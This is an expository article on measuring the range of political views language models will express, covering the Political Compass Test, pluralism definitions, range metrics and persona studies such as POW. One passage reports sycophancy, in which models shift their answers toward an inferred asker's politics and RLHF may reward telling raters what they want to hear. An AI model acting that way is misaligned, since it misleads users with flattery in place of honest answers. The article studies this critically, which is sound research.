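# Measuring the range of answers a language model will give on contested questions

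## From a model's average opinion to the range of answers it allows

People can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, about contested topics such as taxes, abortion or the authority of the state. Researchers who audit a model's opinions usually give it a questionnaire and average the answers into a single position. Some newer studies look for a set of positions instead. They examine which answers the model will and will not give to a contested question, and how many of the views that people reasonably hold appear in its writing.

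Suppose two models, A and B, both answer "disagree" whenever a user asks for their view on the proposition that the rich are too highly taxed. The user then asks each for the strongest possible essay in favour of the proposition. Model A writes one, but model B returns a page of objections and does so again however the user rewords the request.

On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), both models' answers to the plain question score −1 every time. The models therefore have the same *default position*, the stance a model takes when the prompt contains no persona or special instruction. But their *range*, the set of positions a model will express under a stated family of prompts, can still differ. If the family consists of the plain question and the request for an essay, A's range runs from −1 to +2, while B's is only −1.

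Repeating the plain question a thousand times would not distinguish the two. Averaging over a wider family of prompts would, but it would fail to distinguish other models. A model that argues at −2 on one request and at +2 on another averages 0, and so does a model that stays neutral on every request.

### The Political Compass Test

The proposition about the rich comes from the Political Compass Test, a website questionnaire that many audits of language models use. According to Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*, the test has 62 one-sentence propositions: 18 on personal social values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, 7 on the respondent's country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion. A typical one is "All authority should be questioned". The respondent picks from four options, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with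 no neutral choice. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on two axes, economic left to right and socially libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10.

The website does not publish its weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. In their reconstruction, 18 propositions affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, about free markets and monopolies, affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme option to the other shifts the score by 1.11 points on average for an economic item and 0.47 for a social item. The economic score therefore varies more under random answering, with a variance of 3.91 against 1.54 for the social score.

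The reconstruction also helps interpret a default position near the middle of the map, which can reflect either moderate opinions or answers that hardly depend on the questions. A model that picks options at random averages (0, 0), as does one that always picks the first option listed when the tester rotates the order of the options. The origin also isn't necessarily the centre of public opinion anywhere today, since the propositions date from 2001 and, as far as Debevc and colleagues know, the website has never substantially revised them.

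Two older models, DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4, come close to A and B in the example. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, put DeepSeek-V2's default position at (−0.7, 0.1) and GPT-4's at (−0.6, −0.5). When the models were told to play various ideologues, the positions they reached enclosed 5.6% of the map for DeepSeek-V2 and 45.1% for GPT-4. An audit that measured only the default positions would have classified both as centrists. DeepSeek-V2's default score can't show whether its answers are moderate or merely unresponsive.

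OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that tests of this kind often rely on multiple-choice questions and so cover only a small part of everyday use. People ask a chatbot to explain a policy or help with an essay, but rarely to choose among four labels. In an essay, a model can set out several positions at once.

### How training shapes what a model will say

Much of the difference between models like A and B probably comes from the later stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which contains most of the opinions people have written down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then collect human ratings of the model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first so that its answers score well. If raters give low ratings to essays in favour of some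 position, the model becomes less likely to write such essays, possibly even when a user asks for one.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that the method implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise. They compared several models before and after this kind of tuning, using multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and that of US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. For GPT-3 it barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42. These models are now several generations old, and the result concerns only how a model spreads its answers when nobody asks it to take a side. A tuned model could concentrate nearly all its answers on one option and still argue for the others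 on request.

Developers also shape answers on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching written character traits. One trait is discussing different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving an opinion of its own. Where such training works, the model gives no opinion by design, and an auditor who forces it to choose among four options is measuring opinions the developer trained it not to give.

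Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so RLHF may reward a model for telling people what they seem to want to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how this affects a model's measured default opinions. They gave six models 500 US survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no preamble, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The figure fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed, in one added sentence, to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

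The much larger shift to the right is hard to interpret because a model that starts on the left has less room to move left. But the experiment weakens the idea that a plain prompt reveals the model's own view while other prompts distort it. When asked which answer the person behind the plain prompt wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that such reports may not reveal what drives the answers. Still, the default position looks more like one position in the range, brought out by a bare questionnaire, than a fixed point.

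### The Overton window in politics and in language models

The range of acceptable opinion on an issue is usually called the Overton window, after Joseph P. Overton, who was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he was looking in the mid-1990s for a way to explain to potential donors how an organisation that takes no part in elections and casts no votes on laws could still influence policy. He arranged the options on an issue along a line from the least government interference to the most, and marked the stretch that politicians could support without risking a backlash from voters. He called it the Window of Political Possibilities. His colleagues, among them Lehman (2009), renamed it after he died in 2003.

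The Mackinac Center uses schooling to illustrate the window. At one end of the line the government has no policy on school attendance, and at the other every child must attend a federally controlled school. Virtually no American politician supports either. Charter schools and regulated private schools lie well inside the window. Its edges move as public attitudes change. A federal ban on alcohol was once inside the window and is now far outside it. Because the window reflects what voters will tolerate at a given time, rather than what is true or wise, a good policy can lie outside it for decades.

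Researchers who applied the term to language models gave it two meanings. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi use it for a model's range, the political views that a given model will express, so each model has its own window. Sorensen and colleagues use it for the set of reasonable answers to a question. This is a *reference set*, which is fixed independently of the model, and researchers can compare a model's answer against it to see how much the answer covers. OvertonBench, a 2025 benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, follows the second meaning and relies on human surveys to test how many viewpoints an answer represents.

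### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues give three definitions of what it means for a model to serve people who disagree. A model can meet any one of them without meeting the others.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. If *W(x)* is the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, a model *M* is Overton-pluralistic when its output covers exactly that set, *M(x) = W(x)*. If asked whether the rich pay too much tax, such a model would present the case that they do, the case that they pay too little, and any other reasonable position, instead of picking one.

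*Steerable pluralism* means that the model can answer from a particular perspective on request. The prompt now contains a question *x* and an attribute *a*, such as a school of thought or a culture, and the response must reflect *a* faithfully. A request to discuss the tax question as a libertarian economist should produce what such an economist might really say. A caricature or a critique of libertarian economics would not be faithful.

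*Distributional pluralism* means that a model is as likely to give each possible answer as a member of a chosen group would be. If 60% of a country's adults think the rich pay too little tax, about 600 of 1,000 answers from the model should take that view. This suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it is much less attractive in a model that gives advice, because the model would also repeat the group's harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

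Model A, from the opening example, is more steerable than model B. Neither is Overton-pluralistic, since each answers the plain question with one opinion. The Political Compass Test could not detect Overton pluralism, because it accepts only one label per proposition, and Overton pluralism is a property of long answers that contain several positions. Sorensen and colleagues add that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, since a model that lays out every view each time does not answer as individual members of a population do.

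The first definition depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people, across various backgrounds, would accept it. They call an answer *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may impose further restrictions, for example for safety.

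The "or" makes this criterion broad. It admits a hypothesis that almost nobody believes if there is some evidence for it. It also admits a popular belief that the evidence is against, unless one of the restrictions above excludes it. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance, where an answer gives weak and strong positions equal standing, and suggest that a model could state how much support each position has. To build a reference set, they propose surveying a population, grouping similar responses, and polling people on which groups are reasonable, with a minimum level of support for inclusion. Someone still has to choose the population and the minimum. A view held by 4% of adults is included if the minimum is 3% but excluded if it is 5%, and facts about models can't determine which minimum is right.

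### What a model can say, what it offers, and what it ought to say

Studies of this subject often fail to distinguish three sets of positions. The first is what a model *can be prompted to say* through personas, instructions or direct requests for an argument. The second is the position or positions it *offers unprompted* when a user simply asks about the topic. The third is what it *ought to be willing to say*, which is a judgement about the model rather than a measurement of it.

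Anthropic's published aims for Claude cover what it says unprompted, what users can prompt it to say, and what it ought to say. Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, but it should give "the best case for most viewpoints if asked", in terms that the people who hold them would recognise. The word "most" leaves room for viewpoints that Claude should not defend even on request. Under these aims, a model with almost no opinion of its own and a very wide range of answers is working as intended. An audit that reports only the model's default answers would miss that range.

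OpenAI's 2025 evaluation makes a similar distinction. Its automated grader counts one-sided coverage as bias where several legitimate viewpoints exist, unless the user asked for a single side. The word "legitimate" limits which viewpoints count, as "reasonable" does for Sorensen and colleagues. Standards of this kind also change. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

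Confusing the sets leads to bad inferences. A model whose default answers lean left may still argue for the right when asked, and a model that writes a fluent defence of a flat tax may not favour one. The reference set is only a rough guide to what a model ought to be willing to say. A novelist may want a convincing speech for a tyrant, and a student may need the best argument for a position that hardly anyone finds reasonable. Many people would want a model to help with both, though neither the speech nor the argument belongs in its answer to a plain question about politics.

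Researchers can observe the first two sets by running the model and recording its outputs. They have to get the last set from another source, such as a survey or a developer's written policy, so researchers who agree on every recorded output can still disagree about whether a gap in the range is a defect.

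## Formulas for the size of a range

To measure a model's range, most researchers plot its answers as points, for example on the two axes of the Political Compass Test, and then calculate some feature of those points. Two features of the same points can rank a pair of models in opposite orders, and every feature depends on the method used to convert answers into points.

### How an answer becomes a point

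Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's *PRISM* (2024) describes the procedure behind the areas they later published for DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4. The tester either instructs the model to answer as a described person or ideology (a *persona prompt*) or omits this instruction to get the default position. The model writes an essay on each of the 62 propositions. A *judge model*, a language model that rates another model's text, labels each essay's stance on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, or marks it as neutral or as a refusal. The questionnaire's scoring rule then turns the 62 labels into a single point for that persona.

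Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, write the path from prompt to coordinates as *o = φ(f(p))*, where *p* is the prompt, *f(p)* is the model's text, and *φ* maps that text to the coordinates *o*. An error in *φ* changes the coordinates even if the text stays the same.

In *PRISM* the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which agreed with human raters on 88.6% of a test set. For the later study of windows, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi rated 248 essays themselves and found 90.3% binary agreement with the judge. This suggests the judge can usually tell which side an essay takes, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can tell "agree" from "strongly agree", which determines whether a point falls near the edge of the map or well inside it.

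How refusals are counted also affects the result. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi tested 21 models with both essays and direct questions, and scores from the two methods correlated at 0.83 on the economic axis but only 0.56 on the social axis. They attribute the mismatch to neutral answers and refusals, which the two methods produce in different numbers. On average, the models refused 13% of the direct questions and 1% of the essays.

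Suppose a model playing an ideologue answers half the items at +2 and refuses the rest. If the tester scores refusals as neutral, the average is +1. If the tester leaves them out, the average is +2, and the model looks as committed as one that answered every item at +2. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) leaves refusals out. The study's software at first recorded unreadable answers as neutral, but correcting this changed no main average by more than 0.124 points on a 100-point scale, because few answers were missing. The choice could change the size of the range considerably for a model that refuses often.

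A point on the map also gives very little information about any single question. By the weights that Debevc and colleagues recovered, a model that could never be persuaded to defend one particular social proposition would typically lose only about half a point of range on an axis 20 points long, so its range on the map could still be very wide.

### Five measures and two models

This example uses two hypothetical models, A and B, which are different from the pair in the tax example. The map runs from −10 to 10 on both axes. Model A defaults to (−5, −5), and under four personas it reaches (−8, −8), (8, −8), (8, 8) and (−8, 8). Model B defaults to (0, 0), and under four personas it reaches (−9, −9), (−8, −9), (9, 8) and (9, 9).

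In the table, *d* is the straight-line distance between two points, *s₁* to *sₙ* are the positions reached under the *n* personas, *c* is their mean, and *s₀* is the default position. Grid coverage includes the default and the persona positions. A point on a border belongs to the cell above it and to its right.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window area | 100 × area enclosed by the positions ÷ area of the map | 64% | 4.4% |
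| Grid coverage, cells 4 units wide | 100 × occupied cells ÷ all cells | 20% | 12% |
| Grid coverage, cells 1 unit wide | the same | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Width | largest *d(sᵢ, sⱼ)* | 22.6 | 25.5 |
| Spread | (1/*n*) Σ *d(sᵢ, c)* | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Mean displacement | (1/*n*) Σ *d(sᵢ, s₀)* | 12.3 | 12.4 |

A's range is almost fifteen times as large as B's by area, but B's is larger by width, and the two are nearly equal by displacement. A's persona positions are the corners of a 16-by-16 square, which covers 256 of the map's 400 square units. B's positions lie along one diagonal and enclose only 17.5 square units. B can play only a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, while A can also play a right-wing libertarian and a left-wing authoritarian. Only A could therefore give a user a libertarian case for free markets, even though B's range is wider.

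*Window area* counts everything inside the outline, including positions the model never took. In the example, the middle of the map counts toward A's 64%, although nothing shows that A can write a moderate essay. Area also misses any range that lies along a line, so a model that could express every position on the diagonal from (−10, −10) to (10, 10), and no others, would score zero.

Ecologists face these problems when they map where animals live. *A comparison of methods to determine chimpanzee home-range size* lists the faults of drawing a convex polygon around an animal's recorded locations. The polygon keeps growing as researchers collect more locations, a single excursion can enlarge it greatly, and it includes ground the animals never use.

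*Grid coverage* avoids counting the empty middle, because a cell counts only if it contains a position. But five positions can fill at most five cells, so the measure needs a lot of data. The result also depends on cell size: A fills more cells than B when the cells are large, but they tie when the cells are small. The chimpanzee study reports the same difficulty in choosing a cell size.

*Spread* describes the typical position, so a model that alternates between two opposite corners has a very large spread but occupies only two cells. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports spread and the share of the grid covered for models answering as 200,000 synthetic personas. Mistral-7B had a larger spread than Llama-3.1-70B (1.57 against 1.45) but covered less of the grid (26% against 49%). Most of Llama's positions lay close together,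 with a minority scattered over much of the grid.

*Width* depends on two positions alone. Everything between them could be missing.

*Mean displacement* depends on where the model starts. Model A moves 4.2 units to reach (−8, −8) and 18.4 to reach (8, 8), although the two positions are equally extreme. If Model A's default were (0, 0) and it reached the same four corners, its mean displacement would fall from 12.3 to 11.3. Bućan and colleagues therefore also report *proximity*, the distance between where a model ends up and the target the persona describes. They call displacement a measure of effort and proximity a measure of attainment.

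The order of averaging and measuring distance also matters. Bućan and colleagues run each persona ten times, average the ten positions, and then measure the distance from the averaged default. Measuring the distance on each run and then averaging would give a positive displacement even if the model's positions only varied randomly around its default, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out.

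A disagreement like the one between A and B appears in real data. In Bućan and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 29.2 points from its default and Grok 4.3 moved 28.8. In a follow-up, the positions Claude reached enclosed 15.3% of the map of economic and government views, while Grok's enclosed 33.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because the displacement figures come from twelve personas that each push along one axis, and the areas come from four that each push along two. Still, an audit that published only displacement would have made the two models look alike.

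Area and grid coverage seem better for finding out which combinations of views a user can get from a model, if the tester uses enough prompts. Displacement better measures how much an instruction changes the model's answers.

### Coordinates of Capability

Sakhawat and colleagues try to unify measures like these. They rewrite nine existing scores as distances, spans and proportions in a shared coordinate space, and sort them into three dimensions: instability, position and coverage. Four of the scores relate directly to ranges.

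The *paraphrase instability score* is the average distance of a model's positions from their own centre when the tester rewords one question *V* times:

PIS = (1/*V*) Σ *d(oᵥ, ō)*

A score of 0 means that rewording changes nothing. (Röttger and colleagues' finding that it often changes a good deal is the reason for the score.)

The *prompt sensitivity score* divides displacement by the model's noise, which is the standard deviation of its positions under neutral prompts. A shift of 2 units gives a score of 4 if the noise is 0.5, but only 0.5 if the noise is 4. This correction is sensible, but it makes even small shifts score very high when the noise is close to zero, as it can be when a tester switches off random sampling.

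To calculate *output distribution width*, the tester discards the most extreme 10% of outputs, draws a convex outline around the rest, and then measures the width as defined in the table.

The *pluralism score* uses issues with two opposing sides. The tester asks for each side separately, and the score is the share of issues on which both answers fall in the regions of the map that match the sides requested. A model that argues both sides of six issues out of ten scores 0.6. A model that took an extreme left-wing position on taxes and an extreme right-wing position on immigration, whichever side the user requested, would have a large width but a pluralism score of 0.

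Sakhawat and colleagues adapt this last score from OvertonBench, but they ask the model for each side in turn, which instead tests what Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. A model could score 1.0 without ever mentioning a second viewpoint unprompted.

Behind the scores is an equation that splits an observed movement or span into three parts:

Δ(observed) = Δ(trait) + Δ(method) + ε

The trait part comes from the model itself, the method part comes from how the tester asked, and *ε* is random error. A model's positions may be far apart because it can argue for many views or because small changes in wording shift its answers. Separating the trait and method parts addresses this problem, since a researcher who measures only the width can't tell which explanation is right.

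However, the paper gives no way to calculate the split and reports no measurements of its own. One observed number can't determine three unknown ones. Movements also add as vectors, so their lengths can't simply be summed. If the trait accounts for a movement of 3 units to the right and the method for 4 units upwards, the observed movement is 5 units long, not 7.

Deciding what counts as method is harder still. PIS and the spread in the table use the same formula. The result counts as instability if the prompts are paraphrases, but Bernardelle and colleagues read it as ideological variety if the prompts are personas. The formula doesn't determine which label is right. Sakhawat and colleagues list personas among the methods, and in their grid of traits and methods the movement a persona causes appears once as steerability and once as sensitivity. They say a sensitivity score above 1 indicates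 a "critical vulnerability", but the same movement means the model is working properly when someone asks for a libertarian essay and gets one.

The claim that the three dimensions are independent has little support either. The framework borrows from the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. In this approach, a psychologist measures each of several traits by several methods and checks that different measures of the same trait correlate, and that measures of different traits don't correlate too closely. Sakhawat and colleagues fill their matrix with the names of scores instead of correlations. They also write that the traits should remain independent "even if they exhibit empirical correlations in specific test populations", which makes it hard to see what result would count against the claim.

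Width and paraphrase instability can't be fully independent if the paraphrases are among the prompts used to measure width. The average distance of a set of points from their centre is never greater than the distance between the two points furthest apart, so a model with almost no width before any trimming must also have almost no paraphrase instability.

The framework also requires the mapping *φ* to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a text's meaning moves its point only a little. A judge model with five labels fits this requirement poorly, since it can label one of two nearly identical essays "agree" and the other "strongly agree". Adding up 62 items smooths these jumps in the score for a whole questionnaire, but not for a single issue. Sakhawat and colleagues acknowledge that a weak mapping would mix its own errors with the model's. They propose a *judge bias score*, the share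 of a judge's verdicts that flip when the tester changes something irrelevant, such as the order of two texts. This check is useful, but a judge that always made the same mistake would pass it.

### Dropping the most extreme outputs

Width depends on only two points, so one extreme output can inflate it. Sakhawat and colleagues discard the outer 10% of outputs to prevent this. But the range consists of the positions that a model will express, and this step removes the outputs that mark its boundary.

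Suppose a tester sends a model 100 prompts. Ninety are ordinary and produce positions within 1 unit of (−5, −5). The other ten ask for an authoritarian defence of free markets, and all produce (8, 8). The full width is about 18. Trimming removes the ten outputs at (8, 8) and reduces the width to at most 2, so the model appears able to express only one view. If the tester sends the ten unusual prompts a second time, there are 110 outputs, 20 of them at (8, 8). Trimming removes 11 of those 20, and the nine that remain bring the width back to about 18, even though the model hasn't changed.

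Trimming makes more sense for animals than for models. *Reptiles on the wrong track?* describes the usual practice of drawing a polygon around 95% of an animal's locations, on the assumption that the outlying ones are exploratory trips outside its home range. A home range is where an animal normally lives, so leaving out rare trips fits the definition. But a model's range includes any essay it will write, even if it writes that essay only on an unusual request.

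A better way to deal with a suspicious point is to run its prompt again and have a person read the essay. If the model takes the same position again and the essay really argues for it, the point belongs in the range. Otherwise, the tester has a reason to discard that point and can keep the other extreme ones.

### Why an observed range is a lower bound

One essay defending a position shows that the model can express it, but no number of failed prompts shows that it can't, because another wording might succeed. Let *R* be the set of positions that a model would reach under every prompt in an allowed family, and *S* the positions seen in a test. If the mapping is accurate, *S* lies inside *R*, so the observed range can be too small but not too large. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, who used eight personas and the default, accept that more prompts might have given more precise boundaries. Bućan and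 colleagues call their areas lower bounds, since a shape with four corners can't follow a boundary that bulges outwards between its corners.

This reasoning applies to only some of the measures. Extra positions can never reduce window area, grid coverage or untrimmed width, but they can reduce an average. If a fifth persona left model A at (−5, −5), the model's mean displacement would drop from 12.3 to 9.9 while its window area stayed at 64%. Window area is a lower bound only for the outline around all the positions a model can reach. If the model can't express some positions inside that outline, the measured area may be larger than the area the model actually covers.

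With random sampling, a tester can say something about the positions that never appeared. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, divide the possible results into *N* cells and ask how many random prompts a tester needs. A cell that each prompt hits with probability *p* stays empty after *m* prompts with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance that at least one of up to *N* such cells stays empty is therefore no more than *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this below a tolerated risk *δ* gives

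*m* ≥ log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)

and their theorem also requires *m* to be at least *N*. For the grid of 25 cells in the example, with *p* at 1% and *δ* at 5%, the answer is 619 prompts. Each one would be a persona that has to write 62 essays, or about 38,000 essays for one model. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi generated just over 17,000 for all their models together. With only nine random prompts, a cell with a 1% chance would stay empty 91% of the time.

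Even with 619 prompts, a tester could conclude only that an empty cell is probably one that fewer than 1% of such prompts reach. A cell that one prompt in a thousand reaches could easily be empty. Cheng and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only for the chosen distribution of prompts and the chosen way of scoring the output. It doesn't cover a hand-picked list of eight ideologues, which is not a random sample, or a determined user who tries wordings that the tester never sampled.

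Statisticians have a related method for estimating how many categories a sample has missed, which ecologists use to count unseen species. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies it to the number of distinct meanings in a model's answers, which a small sample tends to underestimate. The classic version uses the number of categories that appeared exactly once. If 100 outputs fall into 12 cells and 4 of those cells contain a single output, the estimated share of the distribution already seen is 1 − 4/100, or 96%, and the estimated number of cells is 12/0.96, or 12.5. When every output falls into a different cell, as A's five positions do on the fine grid, the formula divides by zero. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a similar approach to estimate what a model could say but hasn't yet. Its estimates cover what more queries of the same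 kind would produce, so they can't make up for leaving out a type of prompt.

Some gaps may come from the questionnaire. Many items in the one that Bućan and colleagues used affect several axes at once, so some combinations of coordinates may be impossible for any respondent, which would make a score of 100% unattainable. The Political Compass Test should have less of this problem, since in Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction no proposition affects both axes. Bućan and colleagues write that separating the model's limits from the questionnaire's would take a study with a different instrument. But part of the question could be answered sooner, because they have published the weight of every item, and anyone can use those weights to calculate which coordinates the questionnaire allows without querying a model.

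## Persona experiments that measure the area a model covers

In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi report window areas for 27 models, from 0.3% of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Bernardelle and colleagues mapped seven models with far more personas and a different measure, and found coverage of 14% to 49%. Both studies appear to include Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. Mistral's figures are 35% in *POW* and 26% in the other study. Llama's figures differ much more, at about 15% and 49%. Most of the possible reasons for that gap involve how the researchers obtained the positions.

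### Asking for essays instead of opinions

The areas in *POW* come from PRISM, short for Preference Revelation through Indirect Stimulus Methodology. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi designed it because many models refuse to rate a political statement. Claude 2.1 refused 83% of their requests for a rating but only 1% of their requests for an essay.

The default prompt contains one of the 62 propositions, a request for a short essay, and the instruction "Pick one side and argue for or against it." The persona prompt begins with a role, such as "left-wing liberal", followed by a request for an essay on the side that fits the role. Eight roles cover the edges and corners of the map: left, right, liberal, authoritarian and the four combinations. Each model writes 558 essays, 62 for each of nine positions including the default.

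The instruction to pick a side affects the default position. Some developers train their models to set out several views on a contested subject, and this instruction overrides that training. The default in these studies therefore shows which side a model takes when told to pick one, and a user who asked the same question without that instruction might get a quite different answer.

Essays reduce refusals but don't seem to reduce neutral answers. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi give average neutral rates of 6% for essays and 9% for direct questions, yet the essay rates they list for the 21 models in *PRISM* average about 10%. Claude 2.1's essays were neutral 52% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 29%. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, and neither paper states what score a neutral essay receives. That score could greatly change the measured positions of models like these two.

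A model can also take a side for reasons unrelated to politics. One proposition reads "Our race has many superior qualities, compared with other races." GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed strongly, but its essay praised the human race for its advantages over other species. The scoring rule counts that essay as an endorsement of racial superiority. The essay format lets readers catch this mistake, which a bare "strongly agree" would have hidden.

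In *POW*, the judge model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also one of the models under audit. Its agreement with the two authors on 248 essays corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.807. Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement, here 90.3%, and *pₑ* is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The two published figures imply that *pₑ* was about 50%, as it would be for a coin toss between "for" and "against".

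This judge is good by the usual standards, but its errors could still shrink the measured window noticeably. Suppose the judge reports the wrong side of an essay at random with probability *e*. Each item's average contribution to the score then falls to (1 − 2*e*) of its true value. If *e* is 9.7%, every position moves about a fifth of the way towards the centre, and areas fall by about 35%, so a model that covered 60% of the map would appear to cover only 39%. The true loss is probably smaller, because judges are likely to make most of their errors on hedged essays, and a model playing an extremist should write few of those.

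### Areas from 0.3% to 67.5%

The table gives a selection of the results in *POW*. Negative numbers mean economically left and socially liberal.

| Model | Default position | Window area |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | (−5.1, −5.1) | 67.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | (−6.2, −6.3) | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | (−0.4, −3.2) | 56.8% |
| OpenThinker 32B | (−4.6, −3.4) | 53.5% |
| Qwen 32B | (−3.2, −1.7) | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | (0.4, 2.4) | 51.4% |
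| Llama 4 | (−6.4, −4.7) | 50.6% |
| Mistral 7B | (−1.5, −3.3) | 35.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | (−6.6, −6.9) | 29.0% |
| Qwen 3 | (−3.6, −3.0) | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | (−4.6, −4.6) | 14.8% |
| Llama 2 | (−2.0, −1.2) | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | (−1.4, 1.2) | 1.3% |
| DeepScaleR | (−0.5, 2.4) | 0.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | (0.4, 2.4) | 0.3% |

As with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2, a model's default position is a poor predictor of the area it covers. Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-5-mini have almost the same default position, far to the left and strongly liberal, but GPT-5-mini covers more than twice as much of the map.

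Newer models usually cover a larger area. OpenAI's areas rise from 23.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo through 45.1%, 53.5% and 56.8% to 62.5% for GPT-5-mini, and Meta's rise from 1.7% to 14.8% to 50.6%. Alibaba is an exception, since Qwen 3 covers less than half as much as the older Qwen 32B. Size may be part of the reason, because the older Qwen 7B covered only 12.2% and the paper doesn't give a size for Qwen 3. The newest of all these models, GPT-5-mini, came out more than a year ago.

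Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's table only partly supports their conclusion that later models from most providers have moved left and become more liberal. Among the Google models in the study, the oldest, Gemini 1.0 Pro, has the most left-wing and liberal default. OpenAI's default moved from (−3.0, −6.4) for GPT-3.5 Turbo to near the centre for GPT-4, and then to (−6.2, −6.3) for GPT-5-mini.

The study ran almost every model at temperature 0, a setting that makes the output nearly the same each time. GPT-5-mini ran at 1.0, the lowest value its interface accepts, so its nine positions include random variation that the others lack. Each position comes from a single set of 62 essays, so the size of that variation can't be measured. An older experiment suggests that it is modest. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 take the Political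 Compass Test 100 times in each of several roles. The standard deviation on either axis never exceeded 1 point. Noise of that size is unlikely to account for much of GPT-5-mini's window, which covers 250 square units.

### The corners that most models miss

In *POW*, most models reached extreme left-liberal positions when a role called for them, but most failed to reach authoritarian positions on either the left or the right, or positions that combine free markets with social liberty. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe the models as unwilling or unable to present these views, but their data don't show which.

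*PRISM* suggests that some models treat the two axes as one. Such a model makes any left-wing persona socially liberal and any right-wing persona authoritarian, so its positions lie along a diagonal and cover only a small area.

The wording of the roles may have made this worse. *PRISM*'s example roles include "right-wing liberal", although the Political Compass Test labels the bottom of the map "libertarian". In American English a liberal is on the left, so a model trained largely on American text could easily treat the role as contradictory.

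Weber and colleagues used the test's own names for the four corners and forced the models to choose among the four answers. Their averages, again as economic and social scores, were:

| Role | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−6.6, −6.1) | (−5.4, −4.7) |
| Libertarian left | (−6.3, −6.5) | (−6.1, −5.5) |
| Libertarian right | (2.1, 1.9) | (1.8, −3.0) |
| Authoritarian left | (−7.1, −3.0) | (−6.4, 2.2) |
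| Authoritarian right | (2.8, 3.8) | (3.1, 4.9) |

GPT-4 reached all four quadrants. GPT-3.5 missed two of them, although the paper's text says three. Its libertarian right-wing persona came out authoritarian and its authoritarian left-wing persona came out libertarian, as would happen if the model had only one axis. GPT-4's success with "libertarian right" is consistent with the label mattering, but too much else differs between the studies to be sure. Rerunning *POW* with one word changed could test this.

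There is stronger evidence for the gap in the authoritarian left. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other features for each persona. Half the prompts named an ideology in a few words, and the other half explained its economic and social principles over several sentences. The authoritarian-left persona still failed to move most of the models towards authoritarian answers, which makes it less likely that a confusing label explains the gap.

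The positions that Weber and colleagues report can also be used to check the areas in *POW*. An outline around the five positions in the table covers 16.6% of the map for GPT-4 and 6.4% for GPT-3.5, compared with 45.1% and 23.6% in *POW*. GPT-4's window is larger than GPT-3.5's in both studies, by a factor of 2.6 in the older study and 1.9 in *POW*, but both models' windows are about three times as large in *POW* as in the older study.

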